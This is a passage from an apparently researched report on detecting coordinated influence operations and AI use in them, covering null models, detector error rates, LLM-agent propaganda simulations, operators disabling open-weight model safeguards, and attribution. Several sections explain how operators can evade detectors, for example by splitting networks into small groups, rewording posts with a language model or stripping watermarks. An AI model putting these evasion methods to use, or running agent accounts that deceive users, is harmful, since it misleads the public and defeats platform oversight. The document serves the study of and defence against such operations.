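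weight = ln(1 + number of accounts / number of accounts that shared the link)

The news report gets a weight of 1.10, the petition 3.04 and the blog post 5.30. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine between their lists of weights, which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if their lists are proportional. For A and B it is

(1.10² + 5.30²) / (√(1.10² + 3.04² + 5.30²) × √(1.10² + 5.30²)) = 0.87

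| Pair | Links in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | News report, blog post | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| A and C | News report, petition | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| C and D | News report | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| B and D | News report | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| A and D | News report | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| B and C | News report | 0.50 | 0.07 |

A researcher who keeps only pairs scoring above 0.8 finds one suspicious pair, A and B. At a threshold of 0.5, the group also includes C. B and C have almost nothing in common, but both are linked to A, and the simplest clustering rule groups all accounts connected through a chain. At 0.3, all four accounts are grouped as a network, even though D only shared a popular news report.

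Many studies also require the two accounts to act within a set time of each other. Suppose A and B posted the blog post 40 minutes apart, while A and C posted the petition 30 seconds apart because the union had just emailed it to them. All four accounts posted the news report at different times that day. A one-minute window keeps only A and C, the two union members, and drops A and B, the pair that looked most suspicious before. A one-hour window keeps both pairs, and a one-day window connects all four accounts. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, note that researchers have not agreed on any window that works across different kinds of action or campaigns.

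### How alike unconnected accounts look

To decide whether 0.87 is high, the researcher needs to know how similar two unconnected accounts would be. One rare link in common is weak evidence of coordination, because any link that five accounts share creates ten pairs, whatever their reasons for sharing it. This holds even though, in the example, the chance that two particular accounts are both among the five that shared the blog post is about 1 in 50,000. The evidence gets much stronger if the same two accounts have several other rare links in common.

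A null model puts a number on this by describing what the data would look like if the accounts acted independently. Silva and colleagues keep each account's level of activity and each item's popularity, then in effect shuffle who shared what. They draw 100,000 random similarities for two accounts as active as the pair in question and calculate

p = (1 + random similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 100,000)

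A small p means that activity and popularity don't explain the similarity. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p below 0.01, while the more active pair had a p above 0.9, so its similarity was lower than chance would usually produce. For two equally active accounts, the similarity typically expected by chance rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500. Any fixed similarity threshold would therefore mostly pick out very active accounts, the same weakness that Botometer showed with hyperactive tweeters.

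Fewer than 1% of some 800,000 connected pairs in the Cuban data had a p-value below 0.01, no more than chance would produce, so counting "significant" pairs would provide no evidence of coordination here. Silva and colleagues instead use the p-values to rank accounts, multiplying them first across hashtags, links and retweets, then across each account's partners. Across nine operations that platforms had identified, the ranking had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation but only 0.34 for an Iranian one, meaning ordinary accounts tended to rank as more suspicious than the operation's own.

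Those results cover only accounts active enough to score. About half of the operations' accounts passed that filter, and in another Iranian operation only 227 of 2,519 did. Very few ordinary accounts passed it, so about half of the accounts in the final test belonged to operations, a far higher share than on any real platform.

Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that their null model ignores topics. It treats users as if they picked at random from everything popular, so two gardeners who share the same gardening links may look coordinated.

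Timing raises the same problem. Iannucci and colleagues tested four null models on 26 operations and seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. Each model keeps the accounts' actions but changes their times. The simplest spreads the actions evenly over the whole period. With that model, theory predicted easy detection in 84% of the datasets, each of which covers one operation and one kind of action. The figure fell to 36% with another model, which draws the times from the surge in an item's popularity so that a crowd reacting to a viral post no longer looks suspicious. Researchers using the simplest model will mistake ordinary crowds for coordination, but with the other they can miss an operation whose accounts all react to a viral post.

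The choice of comparison can reverse a published conclusion. Iannucci and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggested different governments' operations coordinated with each other on Twitter. When Pantè and colleagues added ordinary accounts for comparison in 2025, they found no statistical evidence of such coordination.

A tight cluster in a network diagram isn't proof of an influence operation either. In nearly every dataset, Iannucci and colleagues found a group of accounts more densely connected than chance would predict, whether or not that group was the operation. When they pooled all seven kinds of action, most of the accounts their main method picked out were ordinary, with a median precision between 4% and 22% depending on the null model.

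Small groups are especially hard to find. In the idealised version of the problem, one fast test can detect a group of k accounts among n accounts only if

average of (−ln p − 1) over the group's pairs > √n / (k − 1)

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 is detected if its pairs have a typical p of about 0.14, while a group of 11 needs a typical p of about 0.00002. An operator can therefore avoid this kind of detection by running fewer accounts, or by splitting a large network into small groups with no material in common.

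### Congress looks like an influence operation

Legislators, researchers, fans and activists all act together without hiding who they are. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested whether a classifier could tell such groups from influence operations. The study compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and random users. For each campaign and group, the researchers built six networks, linking, for example, accounts that had posted the same hashtag within a minute of each other. They described each network with seven numbers, such as how many accounts it connected.

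When the classifier was trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns and groups, it had 98.5% precision and 98.2% recall on later weeks. On campaigns and groups that weren't in its training data, recall was still 88%, but precision fell to 60% when operations made up a quarter of the cases and to 28% when they made up a tenth.

Both precision figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about a fifth of legitimate activity. If 1% of the groups it monitored were operations, only about 4% of the groups it flagged would be operations. Vargas and colleagues say it needs improvement before anyone deploys it.

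The campaigns had too little in common for the classifier to learn a general pattern. One Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018 and then switched to sharing links and hashtags, while a Turkish one used a steady mixture throughout. The legitimate groups also sometimes behaved like campaigns. Three of the ten days the classifier most often got wrong were the days of the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. Members of Congress posted and retweeted together on the first two. The other seven days had no such event and rather little activity, so public events explain only some of the errors.

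Vargas and colleagues use the security researchers to represent other groups with a shared interest, such as fans of a sports team. They are probably too easy a test. Security researchers tweet about the same conferences, but unlike organised fans, they rarely try to push a hashtag up the trending list. Activists who copy a suggested post from a shared toolkit would be an even harder test, because they would post identical texts, links and hashtags within minutes of each other. This classifier uses only the size and shape of the networks, and the activists' networks could match an operation's exactly.

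Unlike the people behind an operation, the activists don't hide who they are, but investigators have to establish that from other evidence. Sincere activists can also be part of an operation. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites research on some who had become "unwitting agents" of state operations. Their accounts would belong in the network even though they aren't fake.

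### Why takedown data is a partly circular test

Vargas, Silva, Iannucci and their colleagues all took their examples of operations from accounts that platforms had already identified. These labels are useful because they draw on the platforms' private records and because a coordination detector can fail when tested against them.

Testing detectors on data released by platforms is circular because the data leaves out the operations that platforms miss. Suppose 100 operations are active and the platform catches the 60 that copy and paste their posts. A detector that looks for copied text might find 57 of those 60, and its makers would report a recall of 95%. If it finds none of the other 40, its true recall is 57%, but researchers could not tell from the released data. Tuning detectors on this data will make them better at finding the operations that platforms already catch.

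Iannucci and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. The crudest null models, which ignore daily rhythms and viral posts, recovered the labelled operations best. So the accounts in these operations made little effort to match the timing of ordinary users. The labelled set may look this way because the platforms missed the operations that did.

A second possible explanation is that the ordinary accounts were sampled differently. The collection includes them because they used an operation's hashtags on the same dates, and it keeps at most 100 posts from those dates. A detector could be relying partly on that difference, much as bot detectors learned to associate tweets about earthquakes with humans.

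### Half a billion coordinated posts, almost none of them political

Commercial spam can account for nearly all the coordination in a dataset. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied every post that X's software labelled as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They found that 1,065,150 of the accounts behind these posts wrote mainly in Chinese, which they recognised by the near absence of kana, the phonetic characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese.

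They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts were such texts. By this definition, 734,173 of the accounts, or 68.9%, were coordinated. Changing the cutoff of half had little effect on this share, unlike changing the thresholds in the four-account example. A 30% cutoff gave 72.1%, and a 70% cutoff gave 66.8%.

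The definition of "the same text" mattered far more. After Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, links, spaces and the names of mentioned accounts, the most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts. Only 2,327 of those posts had matched exactly beforehand.

A language model sorted the posts by content. About 30% carried no recoverable message, 23% offered ways to make money, and 0.038% made political claims. Human coders agreed with the model only moderately, but using their labels would have changed the political share only to 0.035%. Although 0.038% is still about 190,000 posts, reporting the 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts as an influence operation would be wrong for nearly all of them.

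The timing of a surge can mislead in the same way. The accounts' activity jumped on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, which could look like an attempt to bury news of the attack. Only 3 of the accounts' 207,534 text posts in that period used words specific to the attack. Words about X's payments to users, which had changed on 8 November, were seven times as common as among other Chinese-language accounts. Ichikawa and colleagues call this finding tentative because posting by the other Chinese-language accounts also rose about sevenfold that day, which could reflect a change in how X labelled languages.

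X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts flagged as coordinated and 22% of a sample of the others. This suggests that the method finds accounts that break X's rules, but X may have used the same repetition to catch them, so the suspensions are not an independent test.

The method also labelled 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts as coordinated in a single month, compared with 63% of Chinese-language ones. The flagged Japanese-language accounts may all belong to coordinated networks, but someone who posts little except "good morning" would also meet the definition, and Ichikawa and colleagues did not check how many of the 10.7% were like this.

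The low political share applies only to crude campaigns in this one stream. The study excluded accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, which would have left out most campaigns about Japanese politics. It also could not detect a campaign that used a language model to reword each post.

### Planting a campaign to see who finds it

Researchers can make up for the missing ground truth by creating a campaign themselves. In *TeleTwin* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They had a language model write campaigns for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which mixed fictional claims with ordinary-looking posts. They added these channels to their copy of the data, not to Telegram itself, and ran several detectors on the combined data.

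| What the detector looks for | Campaign it finds | AUC | Campaign it misses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy each post | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts carry a shared link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About chance |

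An operator with a language model can defeat all three detectors at almost no cost. A fourth detector compared the meaning of posts, using software that converts English and Russian sentences into numbers on a common scale. It found every campaign in which each channel posted the claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian.

When the channels made vaguer claims once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 for posts written in each channel's own voice. Despite these high AUCs, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

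When the detector caught 80% of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, it also flagged 16.6% of real channels. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect war reports from other sources and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A simpler detector based on shared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war with Iran. Channels that repeat reports from the same news agencies resemble a campaign, so a platform that acted on these flags could silence one side of a conflict more than the other.

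Antonakaki and Ioannidis count every flagged real channel as a false positive, but they know the truth only for the channels they invented. Some of the real channels, which include Russian and Iranian state media, may also be coordinated, so the measured false positive rate could be too high. The measured recall is exact for the invented campaigns.

They also built a fully simulated Telegram, in which language models played 100 of the real channels, and planted campaigns there, but every detector failed. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model, and by the detector's measure they were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones. At the setting that caught 80% of the campaign, the meaning-based detector flagged more than half of the innocent channels. Some of these had picked up the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words,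 so the detector was flagging channels the campaign had influenced as if they were part of it. If language models come to write much of what ordinary users post, detectors on real platforms could have the same problem.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the University of Southern California, used a simulation to test whether AI agents would coordinate without being told how. Of the 50 agents on an imitation of X, ten were operators told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users. In the first condition the operators knew only the goal, in the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they also held regular strategy discussions. The team ran each condition three times.

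| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy discussions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Knowing who their teammates were made nearly as much difference to the agents' behavior as holding discussions. Ballon (2026) reports in the university's article *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

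The agents acted "without human direction" only in a limited sense, since people chose the goal, the hashtag and the team. The paper states that the agents received no coordination guidelines, yet its appendix says the prompt that named the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". At least part of the increase may therefore come from agents following those instructions.

The comparison with ordinary agents also has the null-model problem. Operators who knew only the goal wrote very similar posts, which is unsurprising because they were ten copies of one model with the same instructions and hashtag. A fairer comparison would use ten agents playing sincere supporters of the candidate, each unaware of the others. If they scored about the same as the operators, the measures would mostly reflect shared enthusiasm.

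A simulation like this can show that something is possible. The USC agents reposted each other and settled on common messages without a person choosing each step, even though they ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model than the best now available. Planted campaigns can also show which change in tactics defeats which detector, because the researcher can alter one thing at a time. But the researcher decides how many operators there are and what they want, so neither kind of experiment can be used to estimate how many such networks are active on X or Telegram, or how often real operators use these tactics. Measuring a false positive rate that applies to a real platform also requires real innocent accounts.

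## Use of AI: how anyone can tell that a model wrote the posts or ran the accounts

Investigators detect coordination by looking for what accounts have in common, which doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote the posts. When they also say that an operation "used AI", they could mean that a model generated a post, that an AI agent runs an account, or that AI made a difference to the operation.

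The best evidence that a model wrote a post is a record of the model producing it. To show that a model ran an account, investigators need to know what decides the account's actions, such as whom it replies to and when. Even a thousand AI-written posts don't show this, because a person can copy ChatGPT's text into X by hand, and a simple script can post it on a timer. To show that AI made a difference, investigators need to compare the operation with itself before it adopted AI, or with a similar operation that never did.

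Evidence that a model wrote a post or ran an account comes mainly from operators' mistakes, automated detectors, AI companies' records, and leaks or intelligence.

### Refusals left in the posts

Operators sometimes post a model's refusals by mistake. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes how such posts led to the discovery of the fox8 network. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

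Yang and Menczer examined 100 of these 9,112 accounts and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three dubious news sites, including fox8.news. The 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites became the fox8 dataset. If the 100 accounts were typical, about 2,200 of the 9,112 were bots, roughly 1,000 more than the dataset contained. Because the sample is small, the difference could be anything from a few hundred to almost 2,000.

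The fox8 accounts' recent posts included 1,205 tweets containing refusals, which a model almost certainly wrote. The evidence for the accounts' other tweets is weaker, and Yang and Menczer say they can't guarantee that a model wrote them all. The refusals also don't show that AI agents ran the accounts. Yang and Menczer think the accounts followed preset rules about when to post, reply or retweet, and used ChatGPT only to write the text.

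Fox8 is also a biased sample of AI-driven operations. The search could find only operators who carelessly left refusals in their tweets, wrote in English and used a model that refuses some requests. The revealing tweets are also a biased sample of what the operator asked for. About 81% of them were refusals to write harmful content, but models are most likely to refuse harmful requests, so such requests may have been a small part of the total. The case shows that such networks existed in 2023, but not how many there were.

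### Detectors on essays and web pages

A text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on human and AI writing.

People with a limited vocabulary also write predictably. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of them as AI-written but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the exam essays. The detectors flagged fewer of these essays after Liang and colleagues had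 ChatGPT improve the vocabulary.

Those detectors are now old, and results for newer ones vary widely. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly all the manuscripts. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none, while a similar method called Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%.

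Native-speaking editors then corrected the manuscripts, which raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate to 32% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. People wrote and edited the manuscripts, so both detectors were responding partly to style.

Park and colleagues used each detector as supplied, without adjusting its threshold for academic prose, which may explain some of the worst results. A false positive rate of 0%, the best result, doesn't by itself show that a detector works, because a detector that never flagged anything would have the same rate.

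Commercial detectors can do well on longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, labelled very few pre-ChatGPT essays as "AI". Both also have a "mixed" label for partial AI use. Counting "mixed" essays as AI-written and accepting less certain verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

The rate was also higher per applicant than per essay, because most applicants submitted several essays and each essay added another chance of error. This matters even more for social media accounts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, and an analyst calls an account AI-run if the detector flags any of its last 200 posts. If the errors are independent, the analyst will wrongly accuse 87% of genuine users.

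Analysts can reduce false positives by requiring two detectors to agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram's open model and Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3%), about as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. If the errors were unrelated, at least one detector must have wrongly flagged 5.5% or more of the pages.

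Agreement between the two detectors is less helpful for catching AI text that is hard to detect, because both tended to find the same text easy to recognise. If one detector misses a model's text, the other is more likely to miss it too.

### Detectors on short posts

Most of these results come from texts far longer than a social media post. After Liang's study, the detection company Turnitin reported a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin advises against testing texts that short, but nearly every post on X is under 300 words. A detector with this bias would be especially misleading in a search for foreign influence operations, because it would tend to flag real people who aren't native English speakers.

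Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors of AI-written text on tweets. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on topics such as Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine, and had four language models write tweets that took the same positions. They then trained the models further on ordinary tweets to make their writing more like that of real users, and repeated the test. Each test set was half human and half AI, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

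| Model that wrote the tweets | GPTZero's accuracy | After extra training | Best-case detector's accuracy | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.2% | 49.8% | 99.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 49.9% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.1% | 49.9% | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 49.4% | 99.9% | 71.6% |

GPTZero was quite good at recognising tweets from the unmodified models but useless after the models had the extra training. Its 97.1% accuracy on GPT-4o mini means it wrongly flagged at most 5.8% of the human tweets. If its false positive rate was similar in the other tests, it caught fewer than 5% of the tweets from the retrained GPT-4o, so it flagged them no more often than it flagged human tweets.

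Dawkins and colleagues trained the best-case detector on labelled tweets from the same model they tested it on, but an investigator would rarely have such tweets. When they trained it on tweets from a closely related model instead, its accuracy fell. Human readers were also unreliable. In a study with 250 participants, they were right about 61% of the time for the ordinary GPT-4o and 54% for the retrained version.

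All four models date from 2024, and newer detectors may do better on short posts. The test also covers only English text and leaves out account behavior, which platforms can see.

On real platforms, detectors also have to score posts that benchmarks are unlikely to include, such as very short ones. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's detector gave to each account's tweets. On a dataset that was half fox8 bots and half humans, this separated the two groups fairly well. The same threshold then labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%) as bots. When they examined the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious, and they couldn't firmly attribute even those accounts' tweets to a model. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets. The words "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, well over the threshold of 52.7.

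Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show which posts belong to an influence operation. Dawkins and colleagues point out that many people use AI to write clearly in a language they don't know well. The detector would flag their posts even though their accounts are genuine.

### Images and video

For images and video, investigators report individual cases more often than error rates. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that forensic analysis could still identify AI-generated video "in most cases we reviewed". That doesn't measure recall, because the reviewers would never have seen convincing fakes that nobody suspected.

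Mistaking real videos for AI-made ones can also do harm. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes how Grok, X's chatbot, flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was.

Sometimes investigators can check an image against the event it claims to show. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a plausible picture that a pro-Russian account used to blame Ukraine for an attack on a civilian bus. A photograph of the real bus showed much less damage. This kind of comparison proves that a picture is false whether or not a model made it, but it doesn't work for pictures of invented people because there is no original to compare them with.

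### What an AI company's records show

The company that runs a hosted model such as ChatGPT can compare what users requested with what later appears online. For the data-centre campaign, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) matches posts on X to comments and images that the team had requested from ChatGPT. One short comment could match by chance, but a series of comments and edited images is very unlikely to. This evidence is much stronger than a detector's score because it doesn't depend on the length or style of the text.

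A company's records cover only its own models, though, and what operators write about their other tools may be exaggerated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that had produced what looked like marketing material, claiming that the operation used machine learning to find influential people and topics on social media. OpenAI could not verify this, and a contractor has reason to overstate its technology to clients.

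The largest gap in detection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without leaving records with an AI company, though a hosting service may have some if operators rent the model from one. Operators can also switch off such a model's safeguards, which removes the kind of refusals that exposed fox8. Some developers embed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices, but Yang and Menczer note that users of an open model could remove it. Investigators are then left with text and image detectors, the platforms' own signals, and leaks or intelligence.

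This gap can make trends in AI companies' reports misleading. Suppose that 100 operations use AI in one year, 80 of them through hosted models, and that the companies catch and report half of those 80, or 40 cases. The next year 200 operations use AI, but only 60 use hosted models, and the companies again report half, or 30 cases. The number of operations using AI has doubled, while the number of reported cases has fallen by a quarter.

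### The agent campaigns of 2026

The New York Times investigation of September 2026, which ChinaTechNews republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), covered operations of this harder kind. US officials and security researchers said the Chinese and Iranian campaigns were state-backed, two private companies ran the Israeli ones, and the agents were built on open-weight Chinese models. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards.

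Intelligence agencies may have seen the operators' software or messages, which would be better evidence of agents than anything visible on a platform. But the officials were not authorised to speak publicly, so outsiders can't check what they saw or estimate how often such assessments are wrong. The officials also called the campaigns crude, which makes their account more believable, since people exaggerating the threat would probably have left that out.

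The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's August report also describes an Iranian and an Israeli network that used AI. The Iranian network in that report targeted five African countries and used AI to make polished graphics, and the Israeli network targeted eight countries, none of them Israel. Neither description matches the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans or the Israeli campaign that the Times described in most detail, so the report does not confirm either one.

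That campaign was the work of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in 2023. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on Israel's national elections and posted both for and against Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek partly confirmed this to the Times, The Jerusalem Post reported. He said the agents had left comments to boost engagement, without much success, but that the firm had bought the accounts they used (10,000, of which about 1,000 worked).

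In both versions of events, agents controlled the profiles, but the versions differ on where the profiles came from. If IntelEye bought them, its agents did not handle "every stage" of the campaign, which is how officials described the agents' role in the campaigns in general. The size is also uncertain. A headline could truthfully mention 10,000 accounts or 1,000, and both numbers come from a company with an interest in making the project look small. The platforms could check both numbers against their own logs.

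Sellek said the firm's research, which it calls defensive, aimed to understand how people might misuse models with weak safeguards, and that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns". Posting on both sides of an argument would make sense in an experiment, but also for a firm that wanted to build up accounts for future clients or demonstrate a product. A research plan written beforehand, or a warning to the platforms, would support IntelEye's explanation, while a contract with a client would undermine it. IntelEye's purpose affects whether the project was an influence operation, but not whether AI agents ran the accounts.

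Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. The Times investigation is consistent with this because it covers only a few crude campaigns, one with perhaps 1,000 working accounts. Meta's report also mainly covers the first half of 2026, while IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer.

### Three figures that seem to conflict

Published figures on AI use seem to differ widely because the organisations behind them count different things. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, 27% of which involved AI (EEAS, 2026). Meta found that every network in its report used generative AI. Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, found no major rise in the number of Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X.

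| | EEAS | Meta | Two Six Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 27% involved AI | All used generative AI | No major rise in accounts |
| What it counted | 540 incidents | Networks it removed and chose to describe | 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts each for Russia and China |
| Period | 2025 | Mostly the first half of 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
| What counted as AI use | Any AI-related technique for making or spreading content | Any generative AI it could identify, from profile photos upwards | Not part of the count |

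The EEAS defines an incident as a single deceptive action, and several incidents can belong to one campaign. One of Meta's networks may include hundreds of accounts that have been active for months, and a single AI-generated profile photo is enough for the network to count as using AI. A larger unit is more likely to contain some AI. If each incident had an independent 27% chance of involving AI, 96% of networks with ten incidents would have used it at least once. The true figure would be lower because some operators use AI constantly and others never do, so incidents aren't independent. Still, the difference in unit size shows how 27% and "every network" can both be right.

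Meta also had more evidence because it could examine the accounts from the inside, while the EEAS relied on open sources and could count AI use only where its analysts recognised it. The 27% figure would be too low if they missed AI-written text and too high if they mistook human work for AI.

The EEAS also reports that AI incidents rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025, a 259% increase. In the report's foreword, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, calls the growth exponential, which two years of data can't establish. The EEAS warns that its incidents are a selective sample and don't represent all such activity. Some of the increase could therefore come from changes in what the analysts monitored or how readily they looked for AI.

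Two Six's finding doesn't measure AI use, because the number of accounts could stay the same even if models replaced the human operators of all of them. IntelEye says its agents took over existing accounts, which would have changed how the accounts were run without adding new ones. Two Six also observes that operators are reusing old accounts for new campaigns.

The count also includes only accounts that at least sometimes post openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material. It excludes disposable accounts, accounts that discuss only another country's politics, and the Iranian and Israeli agent campaigns. The total varied between 5,000 and 11,000, so a new network of 1,000 agent-run accounts could easily go unnoticed even if it met the criteria for inclusion.

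Two Six Technologies reports average precision of 86% and recall of 83% for its models, but recall could fall if accounts become harder to tell from people. The firm found that the accounts now post more slowly and that more of the pro-Russian ones go quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do at night. If the true number of accounts rose from 8,000 to 12,000 while recall fell from 83% to 55%, the models would find about 6,600 of them both before and after the change.

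### Whether AI made a difference

Two Six does compare operations over time, which is closer to the evidence needed to support the claim about AI's effect. Between 2024 and 2026, the accounts halved their posting. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones, and the median pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six. Two Six concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it.

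The EEAS came to nearly the opposite conclusion about 2025, that operators put quantity before quality and that much of their AI material was poor. But it looked at different activity from Two Six. Its examples include Storm-1516 and Overload, Russian operations whose videos most viewers can easily recognise as fake, while Two Six followed accounts that stay active on X. Both found that most of the material attracted little engagement. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, allows for both patterns, since AI can raise the quantity and the quality of a campaign, and treats AI's effect on public opinion as an open question.

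Neither source can separate AI's contribution from other causes. Operators could have added languages with ordinary translation software, and they may have posted less because X removed accounts that posted too much. A better test would follow operations that adopted AI at different times and compare their costs, output per worker and number of languages before and after adoption. These figures are most likely to be in operators' internal work reports, like the ones the data-centre team gave ChatGPT to edit.

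## Attribution: naming who is behind a campaign

Even full records of an operation's AI use may not reveal who wanted the work done. IntelEye admits that its agents ran fake accounts, for example, but outsiders still don't know whether a client was paying. An attribution can make four different claims, and the later ones in this table are usually harder to prove:

| Claim | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
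|---|---|---|
| People run the accounts from a certain country | IP addresses, devices, phone numbers, working hours | Operators route their traffic through other countries or hire local staff |
| A certain group runs them | Shared domains, servers and website code; reused personas; language errors | Separate groups buy from the same supplier, copy each other or plant false clues |
| A certain client pays | Advertising receipts, bank records, contracts | Middlemen hide the client, or somebody diverts the money |
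| A state directs the work | Internal documents, intercepted messages, court filings | Contractors exaggerate their ties to officials, and a campaign can help a government that never ordered it |

Working hours are weaker evidence of where a campaign is run than they seem. Accounts that post from nine to six Moscow time could be run from an office keeping the same local hours in Istanbul, Riyadh or Nairobi, or, in summer, in Kyiv or Bucharest. Mistakes typical of Russian speakers don't narrow the search to Russia either, since millions of people elsewhere speak the language.

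The location of the people running a campaign can even point to the wrong continent. In December 2025 Meta reported removing 67 Facebook accounts and 70 pages run by freelance social media managers in countries including Mali, Nigeria and South Africa. The managers had spent about $107,300 on advertisements, paid for mostly in dollars, rand and naira. Meta inferred that they were receiving central instructions because they ran nearly identical advertisements, often within two days of each other, and disguised words in the same way, such as "fr@nce". It concluded that they were probably working for people in Russia and probably didn't know it.

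That conclusion identifies the client's country but not a specific group or government. In a second case Meta was more specific, concluding that a freelancer in Cameroon had probably worked for employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. This finding leaves open whether RT's managers or the Kremlin ordered the work.

### X's country labels

Since November 2025, X has had a page called "About this account" that shows the country or region where X believes an account is based and how many times the account has changed its username. Within days, users found popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Donald Trump but that X listed as based in places such as Nigeria, Bangladesh or Eastern Europe.

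Some of X's location labels were wrong. X showed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, as based in Poland, and he replied with a video of himself in Gaza. X also removed a field showing the country where each account was opened, after its head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged that the data was unreliable for older accounts. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another country, can also change the label, although X adds a warning when it suspects that someone is using one.

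As with bot detectors, even a small error rate matters. If 5,000 of a million supposedly American accounts were run from abroad and X mislabelled 1% of the genuine ones as foreign, about two-thirds of its foreign labels would be wrong, even if it caught every foreign account.

An American label is weak evidence that an account is American, because a foreign operator posing as an American has good reason to fake it. A Nigerian label on an account that presents itself as American is more informative, because few operators would want it there. But the account could still belong to an American living in Lagos, or to someone who posts about Trump to earn X's payments for popular content, rather than to an influence operation.

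### What "likely" and "linked to" leave open

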